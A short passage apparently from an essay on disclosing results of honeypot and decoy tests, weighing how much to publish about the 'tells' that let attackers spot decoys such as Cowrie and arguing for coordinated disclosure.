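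Publishing a test can also give away the tells. Researchers can limit this by publishing the design, the error rates and the general kinds of evidence attackers used, while sending the exact tells to the developers first. They can also replace the withheld decoys after each test.

Waiting for a fix before publishing the details of a tell helps only partly, because many owners are slow to update, as the scans for Cowrie showed. But if the results were kept secret, those owners would go on believing that their decoys worked, while attackers could still find the tell by testing their own copies.
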